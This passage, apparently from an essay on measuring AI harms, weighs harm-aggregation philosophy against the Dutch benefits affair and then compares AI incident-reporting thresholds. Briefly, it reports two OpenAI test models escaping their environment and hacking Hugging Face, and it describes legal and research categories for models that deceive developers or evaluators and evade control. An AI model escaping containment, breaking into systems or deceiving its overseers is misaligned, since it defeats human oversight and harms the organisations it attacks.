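Lost confidence in government is the largest item and the hardest to classify. The affair led to fierce press coverage and some demonstrations but no general strike, which fits class A3, worth CHF 270 million. But A3 only covers damage lasting up to a few weeks, and damage lasting several months belongs in A7, worth CHF 27 billion. In surveys by Statistics Netherlands, trust in the lower house of parliament roughly halved between 2020 and 2022, though the pandemic and other scandals also affected it, and the 2020 figure was unusually high.

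| | Low estimate (CHF) | High estimate (CHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental illness | 46 million | 46 million |
| Financial loss | 0 | 875 million |
| Lost confidence | 270 million (A3) | 27 billion (A7) |
| Total | 316 million | 27.9 billion |
| Equivalent deaths | 43 | 3,773 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from one choice of class.

### When the accident would be worse

The whole affair ranks worse than the accident under all four methods. The order can change if only the model's part of the harm counts, as it should in an assessment of AI. This table assumes that the model's share is the same for every kind of harm:

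| Method | Whole affair, in deaths | Half attributed to the model | 5% attributed to the model | Share at which the model's part equals ten deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 230 | 115 | 11 | 4.4% |
| QALYs | 191 | 96 | 10 | 5.2% |
| Swiss method, low | 43 | 21 | 2 | 23% |
| Swiss method, high | 3,773 | 1,887 | 189 | 0.3% |

If the model's share of the financial loss were below about 10%, its rating on the expert survey's scale would drop to a 3, the same score as the accident.

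The model's share of the harm is therefore the assumption most likely to reverse the ranking. If that share is half, the model's part of the affair is worse than the accident's ten deaths under every method. If it is 3%, the accident is worse on compensation, QALYs and the low Swiss estimate. Both shares are plausible. Better research on distress would improve the estimate for the whole affair, but reconstructing how a sample of families came under investigation would be more useful for judging the model. Investigators could then ask which of those families officials would have pursued anyway.

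### What the four methods missed

Discrimination made no difference to any of the four results. In one, it received a lower grade than financial loss, so it didn't affect the overall grade. The other three would be the same if every victim had been a Dutch citizen. Those three also leave out foreign claimants whom the model rated as more suspicious but whom officials then paid correctly.

The calculations also miss much of what happened to children. Renate Wolbers, the mother in the Nijverdal case, said, "We haven't been able to give our children what they needed." Money paid to her years later can't change that. In an interim judgment in November 2026, a court in The Hague held that the state had acted unlawfully towards another victim's children, because it could have foreseen that years of demanding repayment would harm them (Van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). A week later, three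 MPs from different parties put questions to the government about the judgment (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

The estimates also don't separate out the harm done by the recovery operation itself. It initially failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom it later accepted as victims. Courts ordered it 17,937 times to make a decision by a set date, and it missed the deadline in 14,083 cases. For parents whom the state had already wrongly accused of fraud, having to prove their case again probably did harm beyond the delay. When MPs asked how many victims had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it couldn't give a number.

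## Should quality of life replace lives lost?

Converting the Dutch parents' distress into 191 deaths requires assuming that many people's smaller losses can add up to something as bad as a death, and that a single unit can measure both. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The Berkeley paper notes that appetites for risk may change under a quality-of-life measure, but this doesn't settle either dispute.

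### Four positions

| Position | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths first | Death takes away everything else a person could value. No number of lesser harms is as bad as one death. | Rank harms by deaths, and use other harms only to break ties |
| One measure | Death is bad because of the good life it takes away. Other harms are bad because they make life worse, and losses to different people add up. | Count everything in a unit such as the QALY, with each death as a large loss |
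| Separate reporting | Life, privacy and democracy are valuable in different ways. No unit measures all of them. | Report deaths and other harms side by side, and weigh them case by case |
| Rights as limits | People have claims against certain treatment, whatever it does to total welfare. Benefits to others don't cancel a wrong. | Prohibit the violation instead of weighing it |

Chappell, in *Against "Saving Lives"*, gives an argument for the one-measure view. A rescue can only postpone death, so it provides extra years, and some rescues provide more than others. If lost years are what make death bad, it seems natural to compare them with years that debt or fear has made worse. But this doesn't yet show that losses to different people can be added together.

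### Can enough small harms outweigh a death?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment at a television station has fallen on a man called Jones, who is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to switch off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait, but Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

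A measure that adds up everyone's losses can imply the opposite. Suppose the interruption lowers each viewer's quality of life by a thousandth for those 15 minutes. A billion viewers would together lose 250,000 hours of healthy life, compared with an hour of agony for Jones, yet each viewer would lose the equivalent of less than one second. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that most people share Scanlon's judgement, but the example remains a standard objection to adding up small harms.

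Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends adding up different people's harms, even when weighing mild headaches against a death. He argues that one death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than some larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on down through broken and sprained ankles to headaches. If "less bad than" carries over from each step to the next, one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches.

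To avoid this conclusion, someone who puts deaths first has to reject a step or deny that the steps together imply it. Rejecting the first step means believing that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone else in the universe. Norcross finds that incredible, and it is hard to disagree.

Norcross also argues that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 mph in the United States would save many lives, but few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Drivers might reply that they accept the risk for faster journeys. Norcross answers that the victims include children, pedestrians and people killed by the extra pollution, who may not have accepted it. Hands-free driving also endangers people other than the driver who uses it. In the Texas crash, a car using BlueCruise hit another car and killed a person inside it.

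*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) later used risk to argue that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. It claims that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one in a million risk of dying, since that risk would kill five of them on average. It also claims that it is better for those five million people to run the risk than for each to have a day-long headache.

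The second comparison is easier to accept when each person takes the risk to prevent their own headache, as when someone drives to a pharmacy for painkillers. In the conclusion, however, one person dies for other people's relief. Anyone who thinks that difference matters can accept small risks in daily life, and the value of a statistical life that economists derive from them, without agreeing that headaches outweigh a certain death.

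### Adding up only the serious harms

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle view, introduced in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) and defended in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). He thinks harms add up only if each is serious enough compared with the worst harm at stake, so preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one life, but preventing any number of headaches cannot.

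He judges whether a harm is "serious enough" by what a person could permissibly do for their own sake. Suppose you could either save yourself from paraplegia or save a stranger's life. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but you wouldn't be obliged to. Paraplegia therefore counts against a death, and enough cases of it can outweigh a death. You couldn't permissibly let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a death at all.

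Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people that asked about both cases:

| Can enough cases take priority over one life? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Paraplegia can, headaches can't | 63.9% |
| Neither can | 31.2% |
| Both can | 4.1% |
| Headaches can, paraplegia can't | 0.8% |

Only 4.1% gave answers consistent with the one-measure view. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

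Oregon offers some evidence from outside philosophy. In 1990, officials ranking treatments for the state's Medicaid programme by cost-effectiveness put capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis, and the public was outraged. The outrage fits two explanations. Voorhoeve thinks people were objecting to letting minor benefits outweigh a life, while the philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks they simply felt compassion for those who would die.

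Voorhoeve's view also has the awkward consequence that the right choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if the rescuer wouldn't take the third. Suppose a rescuer can prevent one death, 1,000 cases of paraplegia or a billion lost fingers, and that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. On this view, the rescuer should prevent the paraplegia if all three options are available, but should save the fingers if the dying person is beyond help.

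Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality works like this too. You may leave your spare room empty instead of housing an asylum seeker. But if you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer leave it empty, though you may still house the asylum seeker instead of your friend. The promise changes what you may do even if you break it.

That is a reasonable defence of a rule for making choices, but it doesn't help someone compiling an index of AI harm. The index would rank lost fingers above or below paraplegia depending on whether the list also included a death, just as adding event R earlier reversed the order of P and Q.

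Bourguignon and Mossé discuss another difficulty in *How to Count Sore Throats*. Suppose you should save one person from death rather than 1,001 people from a mild illness. Now add ten people with a severe illness to each group. On some versions of the view, the severe illnesses in the larger group offset the death, and the mild illnesses outweigh the severe ones in the smaller group, so you should now save the larger group even though you added the same harm to both. They argue that anyone who thinks a sore throat shouldn't decide which of two people lives should reject that switch.

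Appealing to equality won't end the dispute. In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) argues that counting everyone equally doesn't settle whether the larger number of people should take priority.

### Wrongful refusals and lifelong surveillance

Voorhoeve writes about health, but his test can also sort the harms AI systems cause. The answers below are judgements, and readers may disagree with some of them.

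| Harm to one person | Could they permissibly avoid it instead of saving a stranger's life? | Can enough cases outweigh a death? |
|---|---|---|
| A police camera scans their face once | No | No |
| A benefit payment arrives a week late, with no lasting effect | No | No |
| A data breach causes three months of mild distress | Probably not | Probably not |
| A wrongful refusal of benefits leads to eviction or years of debt | Probably | Probably |
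| The state monitors them for life, and they dare not speak freely | Yes | Yes |

Wrongful refusals therefore fall on both sides of the line, depending on how they affect the person. The imaginary data breach mostly falls below it. Its 1,250 lost QALYs came from 100,000 people who each lost the equivalent of about four and a half days of healthy life. The total would be the same if 1,250 people had each lost a year of healthy life, but enough losses of that size might well count against a death. Assessors should report both the total QALYs lost and the number of people who suffered severely.

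A harm that is usually minor can be serious for a few people. Voorhoeve points out that some colds turn into life-threatening lung infections. Similarly, a leaked address is a nuisance to most people but could be disastrous for someone hiding from a violent partner.

Surveillance can also subject the same person to a trivial intrusion thousands of times. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, distinguishes adding up harms across people from adding up the effects of many actions on one person, and someone who rejects the first kind of addition can still accept the second. Tracking one person three million times could ruin that person's life, even if scanning three million people once each never outweighs a death. If ten agencies each do a tenth of the tracking, an assessment of one agency's system will miss most of the harm.

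### Rights that don't enter the sum

Suppose a benefits agency could save money by wrongly refusing 5,000 claimants, and the government would spend the savings on hospital care that prevents ten deaths. At 40 QALYs per death, the care gains 400 QALYs. If each claimant loses 0.05 QALYs, the total loss is 250 QALYs. On the one-measure view, the scheme is justified, at least if it has no other effects. Someone who treats rights as limits would say that the agency must not cheat claimants, even to fund care that saves lives.

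Someone can accept the arithmetic and still make that objection because, as Norcross notes, a person can agree that an outcome would be better overall and still believe it is wrong to bring it about. But treating rights as limits can't replace a measure of severity. An agency can use those limits to determine what it may not do, but not to judge which of two past violations was worse.

An absolute ban would also be unworkable, because every benefits system wrongly refuses someone, even one run entirely by people. Supporters of rights as limits therefore need to distinguish deliberate or careless violations from errors that remain after reasonable precautions.

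Scanlon's account is less rigid. He thinks an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. Whether they could reasonably reject a principle depends on how it would affect people's lives in general, including whether they could feel secure. Someone may break a promise if that is the only way to help a person in serious need. But if people were allowed to break promises whenever someone else would benefit slightly more, nobody could rely on a promise.

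The same reasoning applies to privacy. People have reason to want their messages to stay private, and to want confidence that they will. A hospital might justifiably open one patient's record to save another's life, but if a rule let it open records whenever this would slightly raise total welfare, no patient could be confident that their record would stay private. Scanlon also holds that invading privacy can be wrong even without further bad consequences, because it breaks a reasonable convention that people need. This explains why the landlord wronged the tenant by secretly filming them, a wrong that QALYs leave out.

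Scanlon's account leaves a lot to judgement because it has no formula for how serious a need must be to justify an exception. He himself says his original formulation has serious problems. The account is also harder to apply to new uses of AI that have no convention yet. In such cases, he thinks part of the wrong may lie in failing to help establish one.

### "Cannot be priced" and "cannot be ranked"

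People who say that nobody can put a price on democracy may mean that no unit measures both democracy and money, which Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls incommensurability. Or they may mean something stronger, that we cannot say which of two losses is worse. Chang calls this incomparability.

Analysts can often rank harms that have no common unit. No natural unit measures both a mistaken parking fine and a rigged national election, but the rigged election is clearly worse. Analysts can therefore take a harm into account, and often compare it with others, without putting a price on it. However, Chang concludes that cost-benefit analysis can be at most a crude guide when the values at stake lack a common unit.

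The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options can't be ranked. He called these "incommensurable", which is one reason the debate is confusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives his example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

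The same test works for AI harms. Suppose one system kills one person a year, another keeps 10,000 people under permanent surveillance, and neither seems worse. If the two were equally bad, reducing the surveillance to 9,990 people would make the second system clearly preferable, but most people would probably still be unsure which was worse.

Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their achievements are too different to be exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the bad one up to Michelangelo. It would be odd if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible, so Chang concludes that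 Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

Other philosophers think "better" is vague, as "bald" is, or that there is an exact answer that nobody knows. An assessor doesn't need to settle this. On any of these views, the surveillance of ten people could be less bad than one death, and the surveillance of ten million could be worse. Between the two is a wide range where nobody can defend a precise exchange rate. Reporting that range is more honest than claiming that one death equals the surveillance of 10,000 people.

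Regulators can still make bad decisions when harms are hard to compare. Suppose surveillance of 10,000 people is on a par with one death a year and also with two. A regulator could replace a system that kills one person a year with the surveillance system, then replace that with a system that kills two. Each step looks permissible, but the final system is plainly worse than the first. To avoid this, the regulator should compare each new option with those it has already given up.

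Raz also thought that some relationships are open only to people who refuse to put a price on them. He didn't claim that companionship is worth more than money, so he didn't think that someone who accepts money to leave their spouse for a month is acting against reason. But he thought that a person who sees the two as exchangeable has chosen a life in which they aren't capable of companionship. Some people may likewise refuse to put a price on their vote. If they refuse every sum in a survey, that doesn't mean their price is extremely high. Chang objects that Raz's view makes incommensurability depend on social conventions, such as those of marriage.

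### Do QALYs discriminate?

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, called the QALY "fatally flawed" as a way to set priorities in health care. One of his objections was that it discriminates. Saving a healthy 30-year-old who would live another 50 years gains 50 QALYs. If a disability lowers quality of life to 0.7, saving a disabled 30-year-old with the same life expectancy gains only 35. Saving a healthy 70-year-old with 15 years left gains 15. If AI harm were measured in QALYs, a triage system that wrongly let a patient die would be counted as doing less harm if the patient were disabled or old.

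*The "Double Jeopardy" Objection to QALYs* (2014) also quotes Harris's complaint of "double jeopardy". In his view, a person who has already had the misfortune of becoming disabled then has a weaker claim to treatment because of it.

Chappell replies that extending a life for longer is a larger benefit, and that doctors who give priority to the larger benefit aren't treating anyone as worth less. This is fairly convincing about age, because nearly everyone is young first, so a rule that favours the young could treat whole lives alike. It is less convincing about disability, because many people are disabled all their lives. People with disabilities also often rate their lives higher than others expect, so the 0.7 may be mistaken.

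Counting every death the same, whatever the victim's health, is the obvious remedy, but it seems incompatible with valuing improvements in people's quality of life. John, Millum and Wasserman call this the "QALY trap" in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*. If saving a disabled person is worth as much as saving a healthy one, then saving someone and also curing their disability seems to be worth no more than only saving them.

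The trap also affects counts of harm. Suppose every death counts as a loss of 40 QALYs. A faulty medical system disables a healthy patient, a loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12 QALYs, and kills them soon afterwards, which adds another 40. The total is 52, more than if it had killed them immediately. An assessor could cap the loss at 40 per person. But if a different system caused the death, the cap would attribute only 28 QALYs to that system, which is the discount Harris objected to.

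John and colleagues propose giving extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. A simpler option for a report on AI harm is to count all deaths equally and list disabling injuries separately. A hospital buyer or regulator then sees both numbers, and no disabled person's death counts for less.

### Capabilities instead of health or satisfaction

The capability approach, developed by Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, defines quality of life by what people are really free to do and be. A woman who never criticises her government still has freedom of speech if she could criticise it safely. If surveillance takes that freedom away, she has lost something even if she feels no worse and stays healthy.

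Jenkins and Nericcio adapt Nussbaum's list of capabilities for AI. Their 12 capabilities include a life of normal length, bodily health, education and thought, planning one's own life, play, political participation, and living with others free from discrimination. They add a healthy natural environment. An assessor chooses the capabilities most relevant to a system's purpose, finds a measure for each and records the results on a scorecard.

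This covers much more than QALYs do. In the Dutch affair, it would include discrimination against foreign claimants and parents' loss of control over their homes and finances, even without a diagnosis of anxiety. But choosing which capabilities to assess based on the system's purpose is risky. The tax authority's model was meant to find incorrect claims, so an assessor might never think to check its effects on family life.

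Death is also hard to place on such a list because it ends the other capabilities as well as cutting life short. Counting it under one heading understates it, but counting it under all 12 may overstate it. Jenkins and Nericcio leave the final weighting to judgement or to a separate decision method.

Nussbaum would restrict that weighting. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she argued that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each central capability, and that more of one can't make up for too little of another. So good health care wouldn't excuse a government that jails its critics. The capability approach therefore fits poorly with the one-measure view, although both are about quality of life. It works better with separate reporting, or as a way to decide which rights should act as limits.

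### Harms that cannot be undone

Death is permanent, but so are many lesser harms, so permanence alone does not seem enough to justify putting death first. Nobody can make a leaked secret unknown again or give Robert Williams back his 30 hours in custody. Permanence makes a harm worse if it is already grave, but does not turn a trivial harm into a grave one.

Among harms other than death, entrenched authoritarian rule is the hardest to reverse. A democracy can correct a bad policy at the next election, but a government that controls the courts, the press and the vote can block the usual means of correction. AI surveillance might help such a government stay in power by exposing opponents before they can organise.

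The harm from such rule depends heavily on how long it lasts. If a regime has a 5% chance of ending each year, it will last 20 years on average. If surveillance cuts that chance to 1%, the average rises to 100 years. Suppose each of 10 million people loses 0.02 QALYs a year under the regime. The expected loss then rises from 4 million QALYs to 20 million, equivalent to a rise from 100,000 deaths to 500,000. Discounting future years at 3% would shrink the increase from fivefold to twofold.

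No one knows whether AI could have such a large effect. Many dictatorships that seemed secure have fallen, including Spain's after Franco died in 1975, but the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Even if a regime falls, the people who lived under it don't get those years back. The case for extra caution is that a society can learn from a mistake only if it keeps the power to correct it. This argument applies to the loss of democracy as well as to human extinction, so irreversibility isn't a reason to count only deaths.

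### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics often say that focusing on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords took a similar view but accepted that catastrophic risks can't be ruled out.

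In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

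The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen:

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
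|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short (p = 0.051) |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven effects is negative, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in tests with 1,063 people, that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, were better at raising concern about AI.

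The experiments are good evidence that reading about catastrophe doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination or deepfakes, at least straight afterwards. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if people can worry about several harms at once, money spent on research into one can't be spent on another. Researchers could test for such a shift by tracking grants and parliamentary time spent on each kind of harm. They would need to allow for growth in the total, since both kinds can gain while one loses share.

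The choice of measure can also lower the ranking of present harms, even if nobody's attention shifts. Under the one-measure view, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths counts as 100 expected deaths, three times as many as the imaginary data breach. If the guess rises to 1 in 1,000, the total becomes 1,000 expected deaths. Nobody can reliably tell those probabilities apart, so a single ranking by expected harm could move a well-documented privacy loss down the list because of a guess. Reporting the two separately keeps the privacy loss visible without requiring anyone to dismiss the catastrophe.

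## Setting thresholds that include non-fatal harm

Laws on the most powerful AI models have to specify which harms oblige a company to act. In the United States, those harms are almost entirely deaths, injuries and very large financial losses.

### What state laws count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

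- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers normally have 15 days to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second and third require only one death or bodily injury, caused either by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The fourth requires no harm, and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

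The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries. It also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaced that definition with California's and dropped the ban, but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois has a virtually identical definition that takes effect on the same day.

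These definitions imply an exchange rate between people and money, although nobody presented them that way. The table also includes the definition of severe harm from OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| Definition | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
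| New York, original bill | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

No row has a separate threshold for privacy, discrimination, elections or trust. California's law defines property as "tangible or intangible", so stolen data might count as lost property. But a patient's diagnosis has little market value, however much its exposure hurts the patient, so even a huge medical breach could fall far short of $1 billion.

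### A break-in that nobody had to report

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident triggered no duty under SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called the narrow version of the law a mistake.

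OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, later asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. It proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This trigger would not require a death or a proven loss.

The legislature's session ended ten days after OpenAI published its request. It passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day, and those that became law include rules on AI audits and children's chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. But in November, California still needed to get enough information about serious incidents to the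 government, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026). The state's technology department must review SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers every year, but not its definition of catastrophic risk.

### The EU code and the companies' own rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so damage to democracy can count even if nobody dies.

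The EU code lists privacy, discrimination and democratic processes as examples of what a company should consider when it looks for further risks. The company decides whether its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. It also sets its own levels of acceptable risk, so the code has no equivalent of California's 50-person threshold. A separate duty to report serious incidents uses the AI Act's definition, which includes violations of fundamental rights.

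Among company frameworks, Google DeepMind's came closest to a threshold for non-fatal harm. In September 2025 the company added a level for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It called this level exploratory and did not quantify "substantially", so it is unclear whether the 9.4-point average shift in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would qualify.

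OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks it tracked and left it to usage policies and other rules. According to Constantin, the company was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026. In April 2025, Anthropic published an account of AI harm with five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. The account guides its usage policies and testing but sets no level at which the company must stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did set such levels, but in 2025 it concentrated on weapons and on AI that could automate AI research.

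### The Berkeley proposals

Raman and colleagues criticise this concentration on dangerous capabilities because it leaves out slower damage such as large-scale discrimination. They recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, but the thresholds differ greatly in precision:

| Risk | Proposed threshold or reference point |
|---|---|
| Weapons | The model raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points |
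| Deceiving evaluators | The model can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time |
| Illegal toxic content | The model complies with requests for it |
| Discrimination | Ratios of outcomes between groups from 0.8 to 1.2 suggest little disparity |
| Misinformation | Reach increases by x% and engagement crosses y% |

The threshold for toxic content needs no count of victims. Grok would have crossed it by producing the first illegal image of a child.

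The band for discrimination resembles the four-fifths rule, but the result can depend on which group comes first in the ratio. If an employer accepts 20% of one group and 25% of another, the ratio is either 0.80, which is inside the band, or 1.25, which is outside it. An upper limit of 1.25 would fix this. Raman and colleagues add that the ratio is meaningful only if assessors also check combinations such as race and sex.

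In the original, the misinformation threshold is an example, with x and y left blank for someone to fill in. Suppose a model helps a false story reach 1.3 million people instead of 1 million. That 30% increase breaches the threshold if x is 20 but not if x is 50. No company can breach the threshold until someone chooses a number, and a company that chooses after testing its own model can pick a number that the model passes.

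A percentage would be a poor measure even if the missing figure were supplied. A rise from 1,000 readers to 2,000 is 100%, while a rise from 50 million to 55 million is only 10% but adds 5 million readers. Engagement also counts people who share a story to debunk it.

Raman and colleagues may have left the misinformation threshold blank because choosing one is a political judgement and theirs is a technical paper. A strict threshold could class models already in use as intolerable, while a lenient one would accept the present level of misinformation as normal. They suspect that it may already be too late to set one. Misinformation also lacks a natural starting point like the one on the deception test, where guessing scores 50%. Uncertainty about the consequences probably doesn't explain the omission, since nobody knows exactly how much harm follows from a 60% score on the deception test either.

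### Testing the triggers on real incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed rules for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. Some events, such as the theft of model weights, call for escalation even without proven harm. Other incidents must reach level 4 on a five-level severity scale and spread across borders. Incidents with a shared root cause can be counted together. Five of the cases led to escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded.

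The rules worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause and worst for manipulation and psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues attribute this weakness to missing definitions. Without an agreed category, nobody can grade a harm or tell whether it crosses a threshold. People who write triggers therefore rely on harms that already have definitions, such as deaths and property damage.

The Grok images show the difficulty of setting these thresholds. At the peak, users were making about 6,700 an hour. When the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the case reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine categories. They escalated the case after judging the images together as a pattern. That seems right, but it means the result depended on their judgement rather than on the numerical descriptions. The paper acknowledges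 that other assessors might have graded the case differently.

Some harms don't occur as distinct incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of serious mental distress such as psychosis or mania. A rule that counted this as an incident would apply all the time, and one that required a single event would never apply. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Tracking changes also partly addresses the baseline problem, because many of those users would have been unwell without ChatGPT. But a stable rate could still include a lot of harm caused by the chatbot.

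### Should triggers stay narrow?

A rule based on deaths is easier to enforce than one based on dignity or trust. Companies know roughly what they must report, regulators aren't overwhelmed by minor cases, and a court can verify the number of deaths. Other laws already cover data breaches, discrimination and sexual deepfakes, so a law on catastrophic risk doesn't need to repeat them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

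A death threshold is less clear than it seems, because people can agree that 51 people died and still dispute whether a model "materially contributed", as they could in the Philadelphia crash. Existing laws also mostly punish violations after the fact, and regulators don't learn from them that the same model is causing similar damage at hundreds of companies.

Narrow triggers also miss nearly all the harm that AI is known to have done. Neither the Ford crashes nor the Grok images would reach California's threshold for a catastrophe. The Dutch benefits affair wouldn't reach it either, even if the tax authority had used a frontier model. On the earlier assumptions, the families lost just over $1 billion, but over 15 years rather than in a single incident.

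The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, shows that a threshold can be both broad and countable. Gomez and colleagues list its criteria for a major incident, which include more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours and more than €100,000 in costs. Firms must also count failures with the same root cause together. For AI, it is better to keep high thresholds for stopping a model and use lower, broader ones for reporting, because a mistaken report does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

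### A mixed trigger

A reporting rule could require a developer to notify the regulator within 72 hours of having reason to believe that its model has materially contributed to any of the following, counting all events with the same root cause in any 90 days:

1. one death, or serious injuries to five people
2. exposure of sensitive data about 10,000 people
3. wrongful refusal of a job, loan or public benefit to 500 people, or to 100 if one group's rate of wrongful refusal is at least 1.25 times another's
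4. sexual images of 100 identifiable people without their consent, or of any child
5. false voting instructions that reach 100,000 voters
6. a break-in to another organisation's systems, whether or not it caused a loss
7. a 25% rise above a fixed baseline in the share of users who show signs of severe mental distress.

The numbers are only examples, and a legislature should choose the real ones. The Grok images would trigger the fourth item, and the Hugging Face break-in would trigger the sixth. The camera that followed a referee's bald head would not trigger any of them.

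Because reaching the threshold for any one item is enough to require a report, the legislature doesn't have to decide how many leaked records are as bad as a death. However, an incident just below every threshold goes unreported. Also requiring a report when an incident reaches half the threshold on any two items would catch some of these, but it would treat the thresholds as roughly equivalent.

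### How a company could game it

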